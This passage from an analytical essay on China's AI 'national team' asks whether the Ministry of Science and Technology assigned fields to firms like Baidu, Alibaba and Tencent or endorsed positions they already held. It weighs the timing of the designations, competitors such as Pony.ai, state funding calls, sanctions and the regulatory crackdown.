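As regulators, local governments persuade companies mostly with money. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan a year for research on AI models and their training. Local governments also relax rules or leave them unenforced. In 2022 Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis commercially on public roads, although no national law settled who was liable in an accident, and by 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them in the city. Companies also press for the rules they want. In 2022 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national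 political advisory body to propose policies to speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars.

Here a company and the authorities were shaping a designated field together, though the designation may have had little to do with it. Meituan, a food delivery company that MOST never designated, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and received the national regulator's formal approval only in 2023. If local governments treat ambitious technology companies this way whether or not they have a platform, the collaboration view describes Chinese technology policy in general well but is less informative about the roster.

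Cheng and Lim's third subject is the state as a customer, and two contracts show how it limits firms' use of its data. Yitu sold a face recognition system to the railway police in Nanjing under a contract that required it to hand over the custom source code and keep no copy. Yitu also had to return the police's data and delete it from its own systems. Huawei's contract to provide cloud services for Sichuan province has similar terms, with a penalty of 30% of the contract's value for noncompliance.

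These contracts weaken the argument that Beijing steers firms by giving them data, but two contracts are too few to disprove it. They show only what a company is allowed to do, so data may still be shared informally, which Cheng and Lim do not rule out. Cheng and Lim suggest that firms innovate after winning government work because they are paid to adapt their products to the customer's needs. That does not easily explain why Beraja and colleagues found more commercial software after data-rich police contracts than after data-scarce ones, since firms were presumably paid to do this under both.

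Cheng and Lim examine how the state and the firms deal with each other but hardly discuss how MOST chose the firms, which is a larger limitation for the dispute over the roster. When they do mention the selection, they write that the government was "assigning them leadership roles", and they list each firm's sub-domain as a "required focus area". Both phrases reflect the allocation view, but they offer no evidence for it from inside the ministry. Their account of boards, subsidies and contracts is consistent with either Beijing or the firms having picked the fields.

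### The state as a platform company

Yang and Zhang restate the view in between in *China's approach to scaling AI could determine who wins* (2026). They describe Chinese innovation as a "state-orchestrated platform", using "platform" in the business sense, as with an app store, rather than to mean one of MOST's open innovation platforms. In their account, the state sets the direction, opens test zones, helps to arrange procurement and coordinates standards, and private firms compete fiercely within that structure.

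The app store comparison suits electric cars and humanoid robots, where many companies compete for the same market. It fits MOST's roster less well, because an app store doesn't normally admit only one developer for each kind of app. The rivalry Yang and Zhang describe was not over the titles themselves.

Chen and Xu (2025), in *State, Society, and Market*, also reject the view of a monolithic, state-driven system, but they study content regulation and the protection of minors online. They say little about how a ministry picks companies.

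DeepSeek, the newest test case, never had a platform title. In May 2026, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus 2026) reported that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the Chinese government. Angela Zhang, who co-wrote the app-store comparison, argues in The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* that the national AI fund wants to bring DeepSeek's products into line with the rest of the domestic industry, above all with Chinese chips. She thinks it naive to see the investment as simple support for a national champion. The stake is small but carries voting rights, according to the summary of her interview with Alex Yang on Sinica's *The Platform State*.

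If Zhang is right, official backing came after DeepSeek's success and could still redirect the company. But she notes that DeepSeek was already working closely with Huawei to run its latest models on Huawei's chips. The fund may be pushing DeepSeek towards Chinese hardware, or paying for a move the company had already decided to make.

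## What the record shows about timing, competition, benefits and later results

If Beijing moved firms into fields they would not otherwise have chosen, their work there should have begun, or changed direction, around the time MOST gave them titles. If the ratification view is right, the work should have come first. The same should be true if the collaboration view is right, but some part of the state should also have been involved from early on.

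### Timing

The four firms that MOST named on 15 November 2017 all had a product in their field by then. iFlytek had the longest lead. In its company history, iFlytek dates the launch of its open platform for voice developers to 2010, and the Chinese news site Huanqiu gives the same year for its "voice cloud". Huanqiu also reports that the company started with 30.6 million yuan of state capital from Anhui province, almost two decades before the designation. The province's money and China Mobile's later stake make iFlytek fit the collaboration view better than its early launch alone would suggest.

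Alibaba's City Brain was thirteen months old when the government designated the platforms. Alibaba Cloud (2016) announced it on 13 October 2016, after a pilot in one district of Hangzhou that had begun the month before and, by the company's account, raised traffic speeds by 11%. Alibaba Cloud said in the announcement that the Hangzhou government had initiated the project and was leading it, in coordination with 13 firms including Alibaba Cloud. Guo, writing a year later, described City Brain as a system that Alibaba's cloud subsidiary had set up. By the company's account, then, a city government helped to put Alibaba into smart cities, and it did so before the State Council published its AI plan.

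Baidu's Apollo also predates that plan. On 18 April 2017 the company said it would open its self-driving technology to others that July, according to Reuters' *Chinese Search Behemoth Baidu Set to Launch Self-Driving Car Technology in July* (2017). Baidu (2017) released the first version on 5 July, fifteen days before the plan came out, and said that more than 50 partners had joined, including carmakers, parts suppliers and six local governments, among them Chongqing's Liangjiang New Area and the Yizhuang district of Beijing. Baidu's president, Qi Lu, called Apollo the "Android" of autonomous driving, after Google's open operating system for phones. In September, two months before the designation, the company announced a fund of 10 billion yuan to invest in 100 autonomous driving projects over three years (Fortune, 2017), and by then it was already doing most of what MOST would later ask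 of a platform.

Tencent is the least clear case. It released its first medical imaging product in early August 2017, about two weeks after the State Council's plan and three and a half months before it received the title. The product, which screens for early oesophageal cancer, was in a pilot clinical trial. The head of Tencent's healthcare business said the company would not consider commercial uses at that stage, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Releases AI Medical Imaging Product with 90% Accuracy* (2017). Later in August, Di (2017) reported in *Data Quality Remains Key as Tech Giants Scramble for Position* that Alibaba's health arm and the American chipmaker Intel had also unveiled medical imaging products. Guo was surprised that a company known for social media and games had medical diagnosis as its focus.

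If MOST was simply endorsing the leader in each field, Tencent was an odd choice in this field. But the cabinet's plan almost certainly did not prompt the product. Doctors had to grade a very large number of endoscopy images double-blind before Tencent's engineers could train the software on them, which would have taken longer than the two weeks between the plan and the product.

These dates show that, at least at these four firms, the work began before the designations. They don't show who matched the firms to the fields, because a planner would also have picked companies that were already ahead. An official in the autumn of 2017 who wanted one capable firm to lead autonomous driving would have looked for working software, industry partners and money, and would have found Baidu. The choice would look the same if Baidu had lobbied for the title.

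Alibaba's case slightly supports the allocation view. By late August 2017 the company had products in both smart cities and medical imaging, and MOST gave smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent, which looks like a deliberate division of work. But the result would be the same if each company had proposed the field it cared about most, and Alibaba's smart-city project, City Brain, was much older than its medical imaging project.

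### Competition

One might expect a government that assigned a field to one firm to keep rivals out, or at least to favour that firm openly. If the title only recognised a position the firm already held, rivals would carry on as before.

Members of the team mostly kept working in fields that MOST had assigned to other members. Ding found that they often reported such work when giving updates on their own platforms. For example, he expected Alibaba to keep competing for leadership in supply chains after JD.com received that platform. The evidence for the overlap is a 2019 news report, so it describes the scheme's early years, and companies tend to exaggerate to the press how many fields they work in. Still, a firm that thought Beijing had reserved a field for another firm would probably not advertise its own work there.

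Autonomous driving has a longer record to examine, because Baidu has held the title for nine years. Pony.ai, a start-up without one, launched a robotaxi service in Guangzhou in 2018, the year after Baidu's designation. By 30 September 2026 it had 2,768 robotaxis. It was running driverless cars in China's largest cities, covered more than 1,000 square kilometres of Guangzhou, and had begun deployment in Hangzhou and Chongqing, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*. One of Baidu's first local government partners is based in Chongqing.

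WeRide, another company outside the team, had more than 1,800 vehicles in over 60 cities in 13 countries at the end of July 2026. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, covered 30 cities by October. Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, gives these figures and lists city permits among the resources that Pony.ai cannot keep to itself. Baidu clearly has large domestic rivals in the field its title covers, but the figures don't rank the three companies, because they count vehicles for Pony.ai and WeRide and cities for Baidu, and some of the vehicles are abroad.

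Pony.ai is also growing quickly. Its robotaxi revenue rose 165% from a year earlier to 119 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, though the company as a whole was still losing money. It expected to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of the year and planned to put over 2,000 on European roads with the American ride-hailing company Uber, according to Global Times' *Chinese driverless technology firm to deploy over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026).

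A company needs official permission to run driverless taxis on public roads, so Pony.ai and WeRide could not have grown in Chinese cities if the authorities had been reserving the market for Baidu. Their growth is strong evidence that Beijing did not assign whole markets to single companies.

The robotaxi market of 2026 is weaker evidence against a narrower version of the allocation view, in which Beijing assigned Baidu to supply the industry with open software and left the taxi market to any company that could get a permit. MOST's designation covers tools and data for other developers, and its rule of one platform per field did not limit robotaxi services to one company. Cities also have their own reasons for letting in several operators, so their choices are little evidence of what the ministry wanted. The market is therefore compatible with all three views. It fits poorly with the popular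 picture of a "national team" in which each company has an assigned field and the others stay out of it.

### Benefits

The title would matter more if it brought money, contracts or data that similar firms without it did not get. The allocation view requires some such benefit, because a government that steers firms by incentives has to offer them one. The benefits could be close to nothing if the ratification view is right.

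There is little sign that the designation came with state money. MOST expects firms to fund their own platforms, and Tencent's launch followed that pattern. The company opened its national medical imaging platform in Chongqing in April 2018, five months after the designation. *Building chain of medical AI innovations* (JMAI Editorial Office, 2018) lists what Tencent would provide to start-ups through the platform, including AI technology, investment, mentoring and market access, but mentions no state grant. The article's publisher had just agreed to produce journals with Tencent, so the account is probably close to the company's own, and Tencent may have preferred to publicize what it gave rather than any support it received.

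The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) awarded AI funding separately, by competition. Its 2020 call, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, offered 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks. Several were close to fields on the roster: reading tumour scans, translating between Chinese and other languages, sharing control between a driver and a car, and teaching online. Most tasks would support one or two projects lasting three to five years, each with up to ten participating organisations. Applicants for the technology and application tasks had to bring at least two yuan of other funding for every yuan from the state.

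The sums were small for companies of this size. The 2020 call averaged about 25 million yuan a task, and Baidu's Apollo Fund was nearly eighteen times the call's total budget. Later calls had no larger budgets. The Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) offered 534 million yuan for 21 tasks, and in 2022 it offered 472 million for 16.

The calls name no winners, so they don't show whether members of the team received any of this money. Even a long list of wins wouldn't show whether the national title helped. iFlytek might win a translation project because of its title or because it is good at translation, and telling which would require comparing its record with those of equally good firms without a title. The rules suggest that platform firms had no special advantage. The 2022 call gave them no priority and was open to any research institute, university or company that had registered in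 mainland China by the end of June 2021.

The ministry wanted one firm per field for its platforms, but here it could fund the two best bids for a task if they scored about the same and took clearly different technical routes. It would then compare them after the first stage and decide how to continue. The officials who ran both schemes evidently did not think that AI in general called for a single chosen firm.

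Data is the benefit with the best research behind it. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that data-rich police contracts led facial recognition firms to write more commercial software. They compared firms that had all won police contracts, which helps separate the effect of data from the revenue and prestige that any such contract brings.

But a firm did not need a title from MOST to win one of these contracts. Ding, citing the 2020 working paper, says the researchers collected procurement contracts for 1,095 facial recognition firms. Only four of the fifteen firms on the roster are machine vision specialists, so nearly all the companies in the study had no title. Many firms outside the team evidently did business with the state, and some learned from its data.

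This is evidence against the claim that designation was how firms gained access to government data. It does not rule out that designated firms got more or better data than others. Testing this would require comparing firms such as SenseTime and Megvii with a similar firm that was not designated, such as CloudWalk, before and after the designations. Beraja and colleagues did not set out to make that comparison. The two contracts that Cheng and Lim describe are a reason to expect a modest effect.

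### Later results

The fifteen firms' later results bear only indirectly on who set their roles, because a planner can back the wrong companies and a ministry that endorses existing leaders may happen to pick ones that stay ahead. Still, the views imply different outcomes. If Beijing chose the firms and then gave them enough help to keep their lead, they should dominate Chinese AI today. If MOST merely endorsed the leaders of 2017 to 2019, its list should have become outdated as the technology changed.

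The list is out of date. The most important technology is now the large language model, which can write, program and answer questions in almost any field. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek lead the Chinese consumer market for these models, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview whose latest entries date from January 2026. ByteDance's app, Doubao, had 168 million monthly active users. Of the three firms, only Alibaba was on the list, and its title was for smart cities. MOST's known later titles went to computing centres, not to ByteDance or DeepSeek.

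The newcomers are a poor test of MOST's judgement, however. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, both date from 2023, so the ministry could not have named them in 2019, regardless of how it chose firms. Their success shows at most that a company could become a leading AI developer without the designation.

ByteDance's absence is harder to explain, because it was already one of China's most successful users of AI when MOST drew up its list. By the early 2020s, hundreds of millions of people were getting videos and news every day from recommendation algorithms on platforms such as ByteDance's Douyin and Jinri Toutiao. If MOST was recognising the country's strongest AI companies, it left out an obvious one. The company may not have applied, or may not have wanted to open its algorithms to competitors. Officials may also not have wanted to honour it. Singer and Sheehan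 (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, write that the Party began to worry towards the end of this period that such algorithms could weaken its control over information. If officials did choose to leave ByteDance out, the ministry was making its own choice, which the ratification view tends to play down.

Singer and Sheehan also help explain why the roster became outdated so quickly. Chinese leaders at the time mostly understood AI through particular applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Assigning each firm one application fit that understanding, but it makes less sense once a single model can do the work of several platforms. No firm on the list held a title for language models in general.

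When the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) did turn to such models, which later proved to be the most important field, it offered to back several competing projects rather than one chosen firm. Its call for 2022, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2022年度项目申报指南*, came out in August of that year, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ministry offered to fund up to eight one-year projects on "foundation models", the general models on which developers build other products. The winners had to release their work under a permissive open-source licence and take the same tests, and the ministry would keep funding the best.

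Several members of the team did well outside their designated fields. Baidu announced its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023, before most of its Chinese rivals, and by the end of 2024 Alibaba and Tencent were developing increasingly capable open models. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and other model start-ups. None of this has an obvious connection with designated fields such as smart cities or medical imaging. The designations evidently did not stop these companies from using their engineers, computing power and cash to move into new areas as the technology developed.

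#### Sanctions and the crackdown

Other members have fared worse, but some of them also faced US sanctions. In October 2019, less than six weeks after MOST's last round, the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, Hikvision and iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to the organisations it names. Huawei had been on the list since May. Some of the companies Beijing had just chosen therefore had more trouble buying American technology than firms it had not chosen. The sanctions could be hiding any benefit from the title.

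Sanctions probably explain only part of the decline, and the restrictions were not always effective. Ding gives the example of Docker, an American company whose software Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all used. In August 2020 Docker barred companies on the Entity List from some of its services, but most developers used the open-source version of its software, which the change did not affect. The American controls on advanced chips that began in October 2022 applied to China as a whole, so they cannot explain why DeepSeek overtook designated firms.

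The machine vision companies also kept their position for some time after the listing. Singer and Sheehan describe SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk as dominating the world market for facial recognition between 2020 and 2022. SenseTime and Megvii had platforms but CloudWalk did not, which suggests that the companies' dominance did not come from the title. SenseTime later faded, apparently at least partly because the technology it excelled at had become less important.

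The Chinese government itself did considerable damage. Between 2020 and 2022 it stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and opened a security investigation into Didi, a ride-hailing company outside the team. It also wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, the main business of TAL Education, which MOST had chosen for smart education only in 2019.

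Alibaba recovered and is now among the leaders in language models, so the crackdown did not ruin every firm it touched. But the crackdown is hard to reconcile with a single state plan in which each champion could count on protection. By then, the internet regulator had become the dominant authority over technology companies, and MOST was clearly secondary. Defenders of the allocation view can answer that a government able to assign roles can also take them away, but in TAL's case the government destroyed most of the business and, as far as is known, left the title in place.
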